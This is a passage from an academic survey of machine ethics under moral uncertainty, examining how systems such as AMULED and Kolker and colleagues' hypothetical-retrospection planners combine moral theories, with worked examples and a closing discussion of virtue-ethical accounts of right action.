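Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the values for each theory by hand, which is feasible for a trolley problem but not for a household. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, get these values from a language model and include virtue ethics among the theories. Their system, AMULED, first trains an agent on an ordinary task, then trains it further with a reward that combines a penalty for departing from its learned behaviour and a bonus for actions that the moral theories favour.

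The bonus comes from five "moral clusters": consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each cluster, the model (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments) receives a description of the situation and instructions to give that cluster a credence of 1 and the others 0. It explains its reasoning and returns a probability for each action. The virtue cluster's instructions mention Aristotle's golden mean and practical wisdom, traits such as courage and temperance, and Confucian and Buddhist ethics.

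Dubey and colleagues merge the five sets of probabilities with a method for combining readings from several sensors:

1. Measure how far each cluster's probabilities differ from those of the others.
2. Give less weight to clusters that differ more, and more weight to clusters that spread their probabilities widely.
3. Take the weighted average for each action.
4. Combine this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a formula for pooling evidence, and use the result as the bonus.

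Because all the probabilities here concern single actions, the last step amounts to raising each average to the fifth power and rescaling. Averages of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become roughly 0.93, 0.07, 0 and 0, so modest support for an action turns into near certainty. The second step is also questionable for moral theories, because the method gives a dissenting theory less than proportional influence. A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably faulty, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may account for something the others miss.

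Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two simulated tasks. In one, Finding Milk, a robot crosses an 8 × 8 grid to reach milk. The grid contains five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and the robot soothes a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by passing through its square. An agent trained only to reach the milk ignored the babies. AMULED learned to soothe the crying babies and avoid the sleeping ones. It did better than an agent trained on simulated human feedback, though an agent trained with a handwritten reward of +1 and −1 did best. AMULED did not always find an ideal path. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that it would be wrong to wake the sleeping baby to the right, then went right anyway, even when going up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk.

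In Driving and Rescuing, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and pick up grandmothers stranded in the traffic. The handwritten reward worked badly here because the agent trained on it made many rescues but also had many collisions and lane changes. AMULED rescued fewer grandmothers than that agent but more than the one trained on simulated human feedback, and stayed closer to its original driving. It still had more collisions than the agent trained only to drive. Dubey and colleagues also compared their merging method with a majority vote, the highest single belief and a plain average. Their method did best on most of the secondary goals, but not on lane changes, and in Finding Milk the highest single belief did about as well.

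These results show that a language model's moral advice can replace some handwritten rewards, but they show much less about the theories. Dubey and colleagues decided in advance that waking babies is bad and rescuing grandmothers is good, and scored the agents on that. They left it to future work to have ethicists check whether the virtue cluster's answers were good virtue ethics. They ran each cluster alone but never removed one from the five, so the results don't show what virtue ethics contributed to the merged agent. The consequentialist cluster's agent rarely changed lanes and rescued fewer grandmothers than the others. That is odd for a theory about outcomes, and it is a reason to doubt that the clusters represent their theories well.

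The parliament of Ouwerx and colleagues also has a delegate for virtue ethics, along with delegates for deontology and utilitarianism. The delegates are language models that draft answers, revise one another's drafts and score the results from 0 to 1. The parliament chooses the answer with the highest credence-weighted total. This total is expected choiceworthiness with every theory forced onto the same scale. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. After the models saw 40 examples scored by people, their error on 20 new cases was 57.3% lower than a baseline's. The baseline gave a single score and saw no examples, so the examples alone could explain the improvement.

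*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each case three weights, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, which add up to 1. The system classified a set of 450 cases by theory with 88.89% accuracy. This looks similar to combining verdicts, but the weights indicate which theories best explain the moral reasoning in a case. A high weight for virtue ethics does not mean that a virtuous person would approve of the action, so the weights cannot replace credences or verdicts.

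### What virtue ethics could supply

Expected choiceworthiness and variance voting need numbers that show how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that Kant's theory can provide them. Kant's theory ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues see no sense in asking which gap is larger. The same doubt applies to virtue ethics, since a person can judge one act more cowardly than another without being able to say by how much. Programmers can compute a score for virtue, but they have to justify the distances between scores as well as their order.

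In Dubey and colleagues' work, a probability of 0.9 for moving up expresses the model's confidence that virtue ethics recommends moving up, not how much more virtuous that move is. This confidence can be high when the difference in virtue is trivial and low when the choice is between heroism and cruelty.

Combining rankings requires less information from each theory. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason, a manager, must hire one of three people: A, a single mother with no other options for work, B, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, or C, a young black man from a poor background who has other offers. A virtue theory ranks them A, B, C, because hiring the mother is compassionate and hiring purely for positive discrimination would be disrespectful. Jason gives this theory a credence of 0.3. He also gives 0.3 to a theory that goes by qualifications and ranks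 them B, C, A, and 0.4 to a consequentialist theory that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda scores are 0 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.2 for C, so Jason hires C, whom the virtue theory ranks last. The virtue theory's ranking still counts towards the scores, as it would if Jason's credences had favoured that theory.

The voting rule that MacAskill and colleagues develop requires each theory to rank all the options, but a virtue ethicist may be unable to rank a kind lie against a harsh truth. They set such gaps aside when developing the rule. Judging which acts are permissible requires even less than ranking them. A virtue theory placed first in a lexicographic order could rule out acts that no decent person would perform and leave other theories to choose among the rest.

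All of these inputs leave out the agent's motives and character, as the formal case descriptions did. MacAskill and colleagues explicitly leave open when someone is blameworthy for acting under moral uncertainty. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes using several objectives instead of a single reward, so that the trade-offs between virtues stay explicit. This would at least show when an agent had sacrificed honesty for kindness. But as Ecoffet and Lehman observe, learning with several objectives yields a set of efficient compromises and does not determine which one to use.

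### Whether a merged verdict satisfies anyone

In the trolley case, a utilitarian thinks the machine should have pushed the man, and a deontologist thinks it should have done nothing. If it throws the switch instead, both think it acted wrongly. Designers who are sure that one of the two theories is true can therefore be sure that their machine acted wrongly. If it had followed the theory they favour, it would have had a 0.6 chance of acting rightly.

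MacAskill and colleagues distinguish the right action from the action that is appropriate for someone who doesn't know what is right. They imagine a judge, Julia, who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him, acquit him or order a retrial. Her credence is 35% in a theory that favours conviction, 34% in one that favours a retrial and 31% in one that favours acquittal. Conviction is the option most likely to be right, but it has a 65% chance of being the worst of the three. A retrial is at least second best under all three theories. Ordering one seems more reasonable than convicting him, even though it is probably not the right action.

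That defence doesn't cover every merged verdict. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's environments, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. Agents trained with a standard learning method often lied and then did not push. The lie broke a rule and saved nobody, so a deontologist would have preferred doing nothing and a utilitarian would have been indifferent. The utilitarian program voted for the lie because it calculated the lie's value as if it would also control the next step, but the other program outvoted it there. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed the error by having each program estimate values from what the merged agent would actually do next.

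The defence also assumes that there is a second-best action. A deontologist who holds that pushing the man and throwing the switch are both simply forbidden would not consider throwing the switch any closer to the right action.

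## Hypothetical retrospection: judging a choice from each of its outcomes

Hypothetical retrospection, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised for choices with uncertain outcomes, compares options by the objections that someone could raise afterwards. A deontologist who only permits or forbids actions can therefore still object to throwing the switch, even though they cannot give it a score. In 2023, Kolker and colleagues turned the method into a program that can draw objections from several theories at once, and in 2025 they extended it from single actions to plans.

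### An apple or a coin

Someone can either have an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. Hansson's procedure is to imagine each way the choice could turn out and ask, looking back from that outcome, whether it was the right choice.

- If she tosses and wins, she has the best outcome and no reason to object.
- If she tosses and loses, she has the worst outcome, but she can defend the choice because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple.
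- If she takes the apple, she has given up that chance for very little, and she has no good defence.

She should toss the coin, because she could defend that choice however it landed. She didn't need to work out how many apples a holiday is worth. Kolker and colleagues, retelling the example, note that the holiday is clearly worth more than an apple, but nobody can say by how much, and 1,001 apples may be no more tempting than 1,000.

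Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, begins by criticising expected utility, the probability-weighted average that risk analysts use. By that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is as bad as certainly killing one. But after a serious accident, companies seldom defend themselves by calling the accident an acceptable part of maximising total utility. They admit they should have done more, or they blame someone else. Hansson wants a way of making choices that people could still defend after an accident.

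Hansson has people judge a choice by the information they had when they made it and the values they hold now, rather than by whether they regret it. An investor who turns down shares in a risky company may regret it when the company booms, and still think she decided correctly on what she knew. People may also appeal to things that could have happened but didn't. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building can defend the choice even if no fire breaks out, because one could have. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought sprinklers, but he can reply that a fire was unlikely and that the cost would have ruled out other investments.

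Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends finding, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. The comparison should also use the same point in time for every option. Someone choosing between €10,000 next month and a lottery ticket with an even chance of €30,000 in a year should look back on both options from a year ahead, when the lottery result is known.

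The rule is to choose an option that is acceptable from every viewpoint. If there isn't one, Hansson compares the options at their worst. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v. The person should choose the option with the smallest value of

max f(a, v), taken over all viewpoints v.

This procedure does not determine what counts as a violation. Hansson calls it a framework for moral argument, not a complete moral theory. He also considers the objection that it is a detour, since the person ends up judging today's choice with today's knowledge and values. He answers that hindsight makes the consequences concrete and leads people to take them seriously. That is plausible for people, but it is less clear what a program gains from hindsight.

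### Arguments and critical questions

Hansson did not give exact steps for comparing two outcomes, so Kolker and colleagues supplied some. Their program starts with a list of actions, the possible outcomes of each, and the probability of each outcome. Users can enter probabilities as numbers or words. For example, "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. The program also needs the values that a utilitarian assigns to facts and a list of facts that a deontologist forbids.

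For each outcome, the program generates an argument that it was acceptable to take the action, given that this outcome had this probability. The argument stands unless another argument attacks it. Suppose that x is a possible outcome of action A, and y a possible outcome of action B. The argument from x attacks the argument from y if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

1. Did y violate a moral principle that x did not?
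2. Was B more likely than A to violate that principle?

A utilitarian asks whether x had a higher value than y, and whether A had a higher expected value than B. The first question uses hindsight, and the second keeps a sensible choice from being faulted for bad luck. In the coin example, having an apple is better than losing the toss, so the first answer is yes. But tossing had the higher expected value, so the second answer is no and the attack fails.

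The acceptability of an action is the total probability of those of its outcomes that no argument attacks, and the program chooses the action with the highest acceptability. Hansson's 2007 rule instead compares how bad each option is at its worst. Kolker and colleagues work from Hansson's 2013 book, which they read as recommending the greatest acceptability among the most probable outcomes.

### The library case

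A student logs on to an automated university library the night before a test. Library records show that all the other students, who started revising a month ago, borrowed the same book. The system can recommend the book or leave this information unused. Recommending it would use the other students' records without their consent, and they might think it unfair that a student who started late got the reference without effort.

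If the system recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6. She passes with probability 0.7 if she uses it and 0.3 if she doesn't. Her chance of passing is therefore

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54,

against 0.30 if the system ignores the book. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students discover what happened. This gives eight possible outcomes for recommending and two for ignoring. The table merges the eight into four, because whether she used the book makes no difference to the values below. A pass is worth 1.

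| Outcome | Probability | Value if only passing counts | Value if discovery costs 1 | Value if discovery costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend: pass, no discovery | 0.513 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommend: pass, discovery | 0.027 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Recommend: fail, no discovery | 0.437 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend: fail, discovery | 0.023 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Ignore: pass | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore: fail | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
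| *Expected value of recommending* | | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| *Expected value of ignoring* | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If only passing counts, a pass after a recommendation attacks a fail after ignoring the book. The reverse attack, from a pass after ignoring to a fail after recommending, doesn't succeed because recommending had the better prospects. Every outcome of recommending is therefore defensible, while ignoring is defensible only if the student passes anyway, which has a probability of 0.3. The result is the same if discovery carries a penalty of 1.

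If the penalty for discovery is 5, ignoring the book has a higher expected value than recommending it, and the attacks reverse. Passing after the book is ignored now attacks every outcome of recommending it except passing without discovery. Nothing attacks ignoring the book, so the system ignores it.

Kolker and colleagues then return to the version where only passing counts and add a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending always breaks the rule and ignoring never does, so both outcomes of ignoring attack every outcome of recommending. The utilitarian attack on failing after ignoring remains, so neither option is fully defensible. Ignoring is preferred because it scores 0.3 and recommending scores 0.

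| Version | Acceptability of recommending | Acceptability of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only passing counts | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| Discovery costs 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| Discovery costs 5 | 0.513 | 1 | Ignore |
| Passing counts, and a data-protection rule applies | 0 | 0.3 | Ignore |

### What the arguments add to expected value

Hansson hoped to replace expected utility with something more stable, but with a single utilitarian theory and one scale of value, this procedure always chooses the action with the highest expected value. The second critical question blocks every argument against that action's outcomes. Any action with a lower expected value has at least one outcome worse than the best action's best outcome, so it loses some acceptability. In the library example, the choice changes when the disutility of discovery passes 4.8, the point where the two actions have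 equal expected value.

Kolker and colleagues avoid some of this with utility classes. Any value in a higher class outweighs every value in a lower one, so a holiday can be worth more than any number of apples. But if the designers put discovery in a class above passing, the system ignores the book even if the chance of discovery is one in a million. They acknowledge the problem, and point out that it makes little sense to give up a free apple every day for a remote chance of a holiday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the same difficulty for both consequentialists and their opponents, since a tiny probability of breaking a very weighty moral constraint can also determine a decision.

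The second critical question also settles, without much argument, how a deontologist should treat risk. As van de Poel observes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025), most traditional moral theories leave this open. It is unclear, for example, what a Kantian should think of an action with a 1% chance of using someone merely as a means. Forbidding any risk would rule out too many actions, and a cut-off probability would need its own justification. The 2023 program favours the action less likely to break the rule, which is a reasonable choice but one made by the programmers rather than drawn from Kant.

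The arguments do give reasons that people can inspect. Van de Poel objects to maximising expected choiceworthiness partly because nobody can justify the resulting decision with moral reasons. In the library example, by contrast, the system can report that it ignored the book because recommending it would have broken data-protection law. Kolker and colleagues compare this to an ordinary conversation in which one person criticises a choice for breaking a principle, and the person who made it replies that the alternative was more likely to break a different principle. However, their critical questions do not allow this reply, because a defence has to concern the same principle as the attack. As a result, every option can be open to attack when two theories disagree.

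### From single actions to plans

The library system chooses once, but a robot or a person in Hal's position makes a series of choices. In 2025, Kolker and colleagues therefore adapted the procedure to Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. The options are policies, which specify the action to take in each state at each time, and the outcomes are histories, which are complete sequences of states and actions up to a time limit.

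They call their model a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process. It adds three things to an ordinary one:

- **Moral considerations.** Each records one kind of morally relevant information. It attaches a judgement to every step and has a rule for combining judgements over time and across probabilities. For utility, the rule adds the value of a step to the expected value of what follows. For an absolute law, any chance of breaking the law counts as breaking it.
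- **Moral theories.** Each uses one or more considerations and has its own version of the critical questions. In the 2025 paper, every theory uses just one consideration.
- **A ranking of theories, with ties allowed.** If a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack, an attack from a lower-ranked theory does not count.

The program treats laws more strictly than it did in 2023, when it compared probabilities. Under an absolute law, it now treats a policy with a 1% chance of breaking that law the same as one with a 99% chance.

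The program chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, which is

N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of attacks on the argument from h),

where the sum covers every history h that can follow from policy π. A score of 0 means that no attack succeeds. Kolker and colleagues, following Hansson, regard a case in which every policy scores above 0 as a moral dilemma.

The planner first discards any policy that is worse than another on at least one consideration and no better on the rest. It then compares the remaining policies by argument. A second version adds practical costs, a budget and a goal, because a perfectly ethical policy might never get anything done. The paper's example is an investment system that keeps donating to charity until the business is bankrupt. A budget lets the system donate for a while and still have enough left to do its job.

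### The Lost Insulin experiment

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version of Hal and Carla's case. Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, a wait divided into 20 steps. In each step without insulin, he dies with probability 0.6. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught and forced to wait. He can then search for the insulin, leave money for it, steal it or go home. A large payment has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost and a small one has a 0.1 chance. Once Carla has lost her insulin, she dies with probability 0.1 in each step.

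They split utilitarianism into two theories, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's. In some runs, they added an absolute rule against stealing, or a rule that allows stealing with compensation. The expected values in the table measure how well Hal and Carla fare, and higher numbers are better.

| Theories and ranking | Hal | Carla | Policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
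| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | −10.21 | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0.237 |
| With stealing allowed if Hal compensates | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The choices look sensible. If Hal and Carla rank equally, Hal should steal because he is in much greater danger than Carla. If Carla ranks first, he should wait because any risk to her is unacceptable.

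Kolker and colleagues' explanation of the first score is less convincing. They suggest that it is above 0 because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway, but stealing gives Hal his best prospects, so the second critical question should protect those outcomes from any attack on his behalf. The score seems instead to be the probability that Hal's theft leads to Carla's death. Hal obtains the insulin only if he survives the journey, is not caught and survives the search, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then has about a 0.85 chance of dying in the remaining 18 steps, and 0.128 × 0.85 is 0.109, which matches the score.

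The other scores fit this account. The rule against stealing adds the probability of a theft, which gives 0.109 + 0.128 = 0.237. With the compensation rule, only the 30% of thefts that the payment doesn't cover count against Hal, which gives 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.147. The published table ranks Carla's theory below Hal's in this last run, but the score fits only if the two theories rank equally.

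Two more runs included the budget, which was equal to the cost of 18.5 steps. The planner chose the policy that was best for Carla within the budget, with an expected value of −0.77 for her and a non-acceptability of 0. One of these runs included the absolute rule against stealing, and the policy broke it. Nothing attacked the policy because waiting at home would have exceeded the budget, so every remaining policy involved some chance of theft. A policy can therefore score 0 without every theory approving of it, if the program has already removed the alternatives that a deontologist would prefer.

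The runs were fast, taking between 44 and 59 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop for a problem with 286 combinations of state and time. Adding the rule against stealing to the two welfare theories raised the time from 44.5 to 59.2 milliseconds. Without the budget, the planner explored 243 of the 286 combinations and made 2,472 updates to its estimates. With practical costs, it explored 271 combinations and made 2,822 updates.

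Larger problems could take much more computation. Kolker's code for the planner, published under the name sameysimon as *The Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection (MEHR) Planner*, includes a generator of random test problems. The number of states in these problems grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions per state and two possible results per action, ten steps produce about 1.4 million states.

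### Counting objections

The formula for non-acceptability counts every attacking argument. But Kolker and colleagues also describe non-acceptability in words, as the probability of reaching an indefensible outcome, calculated for each moral theory. Under that description, each theory counts only once against an outcome, however many of its arguments attack it. The results in the table fit the description better than the formula.

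The difference matters even in the library case. With the data-protection rule and equal ranks, counting each theory once gives recommending a score of 1 and ignoring a score of 0.7, so the system ignores the book. If one counts every attacker, both outcomes of ignoring attack each outcome of recommending, which gives recommending a score of 2. The score for ignoring depends on how the modeller has divided up the ways in which the student could pass after a recommendation:

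| Passing outcomes listed separately | Score for ignoring | Score for recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pass) | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 2 | Ignore |
| 2 (discovery or not) | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 2 | Ignore |
| 4 (also whether she used the book) | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 2 | Recommend |

The chance of passing is the same in all three rows. The system's choice changes only because someone described the case in more detail. The 2025 planner partly prevents this by merging histories that have the same value under every consideration. But a trivial difference in value, such as a tiny penalty for carrying the book home, would stop it from merging them.

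Counting each theory once solves the problem for outcomes, but adding a similar theory can still change the decision. Suppose the designers add a second theory based only on whether the student passes, perhaps to represent the university's interests. The score for ignoring the book doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 while the score for recommending it stays at 1, so the system now recommends it. Ecoffet and Lehman met a similar problem when they split deontology in two in their voting system.

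The Lost Insulin experiment contains such a split. Hal's and Carla's values add up to −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting. A single utilitarian theory that counted both lives would therefore favour stealing, which would have a non-acceptability of 0. The dilemma appears only because Hal and Carla have separate theories. Hansson's criticism of risk analysts for letting one person's benefit cancel another's loss gives some support for separating them. But a designer then needs a principle for deciding who gets a separate theory, and neither paper provides one.

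Raising the chance of success can also reverse the planner's recommendation, even though the benefit to Hal and the danger to Carla grow in the same proportion. In the experiment, Hal has only a 0.128 chance of getting the insulin if he tries. Under the rule against stealing, stealing scores 0.237 and waiting about 1, so the planner recommends stealing. If Hal were certain to get the insulin, the theft would add 1 to the score and Carla's likely death about 0.85, for a total of 1.85. Waiting would still score about 1, because Hal almost certainly dies and his theory attacks each of those outcomes, so the planner would recommend waiting. A break-in that usually fails scores low because it seldom wrongs anybody.

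The 2023 measure avoids the problems with splitting because it records only whether an outcome is open to attack, so a second attack changes nothing. However, it can't distinguish an outcome that violates one theory from an outcome that violates them all. Kolker and colleagues warn that some theories are incompatible and that combining them could lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions. They give no example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose that recommending the book guarantees a pass and a breach of data protection, while ignoring it guarantees a fail and no breach. A third option, an untried search tool, has a 0.1 chance of finding the book without using anyone's records and a 0.9 chance of leaking the records and finding nothing.

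Recommending has an acceptability of 0 because it breaks the rule, and ignoring also has 0 because the student could have passed. The search tool has 0.1 because nobody could object to its lucky outcome, which happens one time in ten. The program would therefore choose the tool, even though the other nine times it breaks the rule and the student still fails. Counting each theory's attacks separately, as in 2025, gives the tool a score of 1.8 and the other options 1 each, so the tool is rejected. Hansson's 2007 rule would presumably reject it too, because a leak that helps nobody is harder to defend than a leak that helps the student or a failure without a leak.

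The worked example for the 2023 program and the algorithm printed in the paper also differ in how they handle two outcomes that attack each other. In the library case, a pass after recommending attacks a fail after ignoring on utilitarian grounds, and the fail attacks the pass on deontological grounds. The worked example counts both attacks, so ignoring scores 0.3. The printed algorithm cancels them, so ignoring would score 1. The choice is the same either way in this case, but not in the apple-or-coin case once there is a rule against gambling. There, the apple and the coin tie at 0 if both attacks count, but the apple wins by 1 to 0.5 if they cancel.

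### What the endpoint leaves out

Hansson asks people to evaluate the whole process that led to an outcome, as well as the final state. Kolker and colleagues look back only from the end of each history, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Their program still keeps some information about earlier events. If Hal breaks the law in the second step, the violation remains recorded through the last step, and gains and losses of welfare add up over time.

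But adding the values can hide a wrong. If someone suffers a harm worth −5 and later receives compensation worth +5, the total is 0, the same as if neither had happened. Kolker and colleagues (2023) raise this case and ask whether we can ignore unhappiness that the agent caused and later compensated for. A person looking back before the compensation arrived would have an objection that is gone by the end of the history.

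The program can also overlook a wrong when the victim is lucky. The first critical question requires an outcome to be worse than an alternative, so no attack on Carla's behalf succeeds in the histories where Hal takes her insulin and she survives, even though he put her in serious danger. Hansson holds that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by other people, though stronger reasons can override it. He accepts ordinary risks such as traffic because they belong to an exchange that benefits everyone, including those at risk. Hal's theft is not part of any such exchange, and in Hansson's version Carla could complain about it even if she survived. The program counts her survival in Hal's favour, apart from any objection to the theft itself.

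### Virtue ethics in the two papers

Hansson's procedure can include judgements of character. Kolker and colleagues note that he defines consequences broadly enough to include agency, virtue, intentions and anything else that matters for moral appraisal. They describe a case more narrowly, using only true-or-false facts, their values and a list of which facts are forbidden.

In 2023 they named virtue ethics, along with deontology and contractualism, among the theories a framework like theirs should be able to combine. They implemented a consequentialist theory and a deontological one, and left virtue ethics to future work as one of the theories they would like to try "to see how easily they answer the critical questions". They also described Atkinson and Bench-Capon's earlier system, which attaches values to arguments, as aligned with virtue ethics. This is a loose use of the term, because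 values such as life and freedom are things an action can promote, not traits of the person who acts.

The experiments that Kolker and colleagues report in 2025 use only utility-based theories and absolute rules. Sameysimon lists four types of theory in the code: Utility, Absolute, Maximin and Ordinal. None of them is a virtue theory.

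## What virtue ethics judges, and whether it can guide a choice

To answer critical questions like those in Kolker and colleagues' program, a virtue ethicist has to move from judging a person to judging what that person did. Virtue ethicists disagree about how to do this.

### Virtue, the mean and practical wisdom

A virtue is a stable disposition that shapes what someone notices, feels, wants and does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses honesty as an example. Honest people tell the truth and don't cheat, but the same is true of someone who is afraid of getting caught. An honest person refrains because cheating would be dishonest, and she cares about honesty in the rest of her life too. She prefers honest friends, brings up her children to be honest and isn't amused by stories of successful fraud.

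Virtue ethics judges feelings as well as conduct. Someone who longs to keep a stranger's dropped purse and returns it only after a struggle shows what followers of Aristotle call continence, or strength of will. A fully virtuous person returns it without a struggle. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, explains the difference by arguing that in a virtuous person some reasons silence others instead of outweighing them. A brave person values her life, and the size of a risk helps determine whether courage requires her to face it. But once she sees that she must face it, the danger no longer strikes her as a reason to run away. If McDowell is right, a method that adds up weighted reasons misdescribes how a virtuous person thinks, even when it leads to the same action.

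Aristotle places each virtue of character between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. Courage lies between rashness and cowardice, and generosity between wastefulness and stinginess. Great anger can be the right response to a great wrong, so this doctrine of the mean doesn't call for moderation in everything. Some actions also have no mean. Aristotle holds that words such as "theft" and "murder" already imply that the action is wrong, so there is no right amount of theft. A virtue ethicist who approves of Hal taking Carla's insulin must therefore say either that taking it to survive isn't theft or that Aristotle was too strict.

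The doctrine does not specify where the mean lies in a particular case. Aristotle says it lies where a person of practical wisdom would place it. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by comparing a virtuous adult with a nice child. Both mean well, but the child may hide a hurtful truth from someone who needs to know it, because he doesn't yet understand what benefits people. The adult has learned from experience the likely results of her actions and which features of a situation matter most.

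### Four accounts of right action

Aristotle distinguishes doing a just act from acting justly. He compares this to writing, where someone may put a few words together correctly by accident or because another person prompts him. To act justly, a person must know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake and do it from a settled disposition. Modern virtue ethicists disagree about how many of these conditions an action must meet to be right.

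Two versions of the Lost Insulin case show the disagreement. In the first, a careful Hal has good reason to think that he will die before his delivery arrives. He takes only as much of Carla's insulin as he needs and leaves money for her to replace it. By bad luck the pharmacy has run out, and Carla dies. Unknown to Hal, his delivery was minutes away, so both would have lived if he had waited. In the second, a callous Hal does the same things, but he does not care whether Carla lives and leaves the money only to avoid prosecution. His delivery really is hours away, Carla replaces her insulin in time, and both survive. Suppose also that a virtuous person who knew only what Hal knew would take the insulin and leave the money.

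According to the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. She added "acting in character" in 1996, five years after her first version, so that a virtuous person's occasional lapses would not count as right. By this standard both Hals acted rightly, because each did what a virtuous person would have done. The philosopher Justin Oakley describes a stricter reading that also requires the agent to act from the right motives, and the callous Hal would fail that requirement.

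In *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, Swanton (2001) objects that virtuous people are not always qualified to decide. A kind and honest person may know nothing about medicine. Even the wisest person shares the ignorance of her time, so a benevolent and careful policymaker may adopt an environmental policy that turns out to be disastrous. Swanton does not think anyone could call that policy right, even if adopting it was wise.

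For Michael Slote, an action is right if and only if it expresses an admirable motive, or at least no deplorable one. By this standard, the careful Hal acted rightly and the callous Hal did not, although only the callous Hal's choice left everyone alive. Slote's critics worry about well-meaning fools. He replies that people who really want to help will take the trouble to find out the facts, but Swanton points out that someone can be unaware of her own ignorance without being arrogant. Slote's account also gives Hal little help at Carla's door, because he could break in or go home from equally good motives.

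On Swanton's own account, an act is virtuous in some respect, such as generosity, if and only if it hits the target of that virtue, which is what the virtue aims at. An act is right if and only if it is virtuous overall. Benevolence usually aims at other people's good, so an agent can miss its target through bad luck. Determination aims only at sustained effort, so someone can hit its target and still fail at the task. Swanton considers whether a right act must be the best available, good enough, or merely not vicious overall. She prefers the first standard, and calls acts that are only good enough "all right".

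The careful Hal missed the target of benevolence, since waiting would have saved both lives. He did not act rightly, but Swanton separates wrongness from blame, and he is not to blame. Her verdict on the callous Hal depends on the context. She says a large gift made with bad grace can still be generous when the need is great, but perhaps not in a personal setting where the recipients notice the hostility. An emergency seems closer to the first situation, which would make his act right.

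*Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) starts from exemplars, the people whom others find most admirable. A right act is one that an admirable person would judge the balance of reasons to favour in the circumstances. A duty is an act that such a person would feel compelled to do and guilty about not doing. Both Hals acted rightly by the first definition, because it does not mention their own motives. If an admirable person would feel guilty about taking the insulin without paying, but not about risking her own life by waiting, then taking it was right but only paying for it was a duty. Some machine ethicists have tried to turn exemplarism into programs.

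| Account | Careful Hal (Carla dies) | Callous Hal (both live) |
|---|---|---|
| Hursthouse | Right | Right, unless rightness also requires good motives |
| Slote | Right | Wrong |
| Swanton | Not right, but not blameworthy | Depends on context, probably right |
| Zagzebski | Right | Right |

Anyone who asks for virtue ethics' verdict on Hal must therefore say which account they mean. The entries in the first column depend on whether unforeseeable results count, and those in the second depend on whether Hal's actual motive counts. The table also relies on an assumption about what a virtuous person would do, and that is what Hal most needs to know.

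### Whether a code could capture what a virtuous person knows

McDowell's argument that nobody could write this knowledge down as a code has four steps:

1. A virtuous person reliably judges what each situation requires.
2. A code could reproduce those judgements only if each one followed logically from the code's universal principles and the facts of the case.
3. However carefully someone writes the principles, there will be cases where applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong, and not because she has changed her mind.
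4. Therefore no code captures what a virtuous person knows.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. McDowell supports that step with ordinary moral experience and with Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Neither proves it, and a defender of codes could reply that whoever writes the code should keep adding exceptions.

McDowell spends more effort on the worry that a judgement without a rule behind it is only a whim. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, a pupil learns to add 2, writes the series correctly up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced he is doing the same as before. Nothing the pupil had written earlier ruled this out. McDowell concludes that people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as the same. If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, moral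 judgement can depend on them too and still be knowledge. The comparison is weaker where people's responses differ, and McDowell accepts that ethics has hard cases that argument cannot settle, while mathematics has none.

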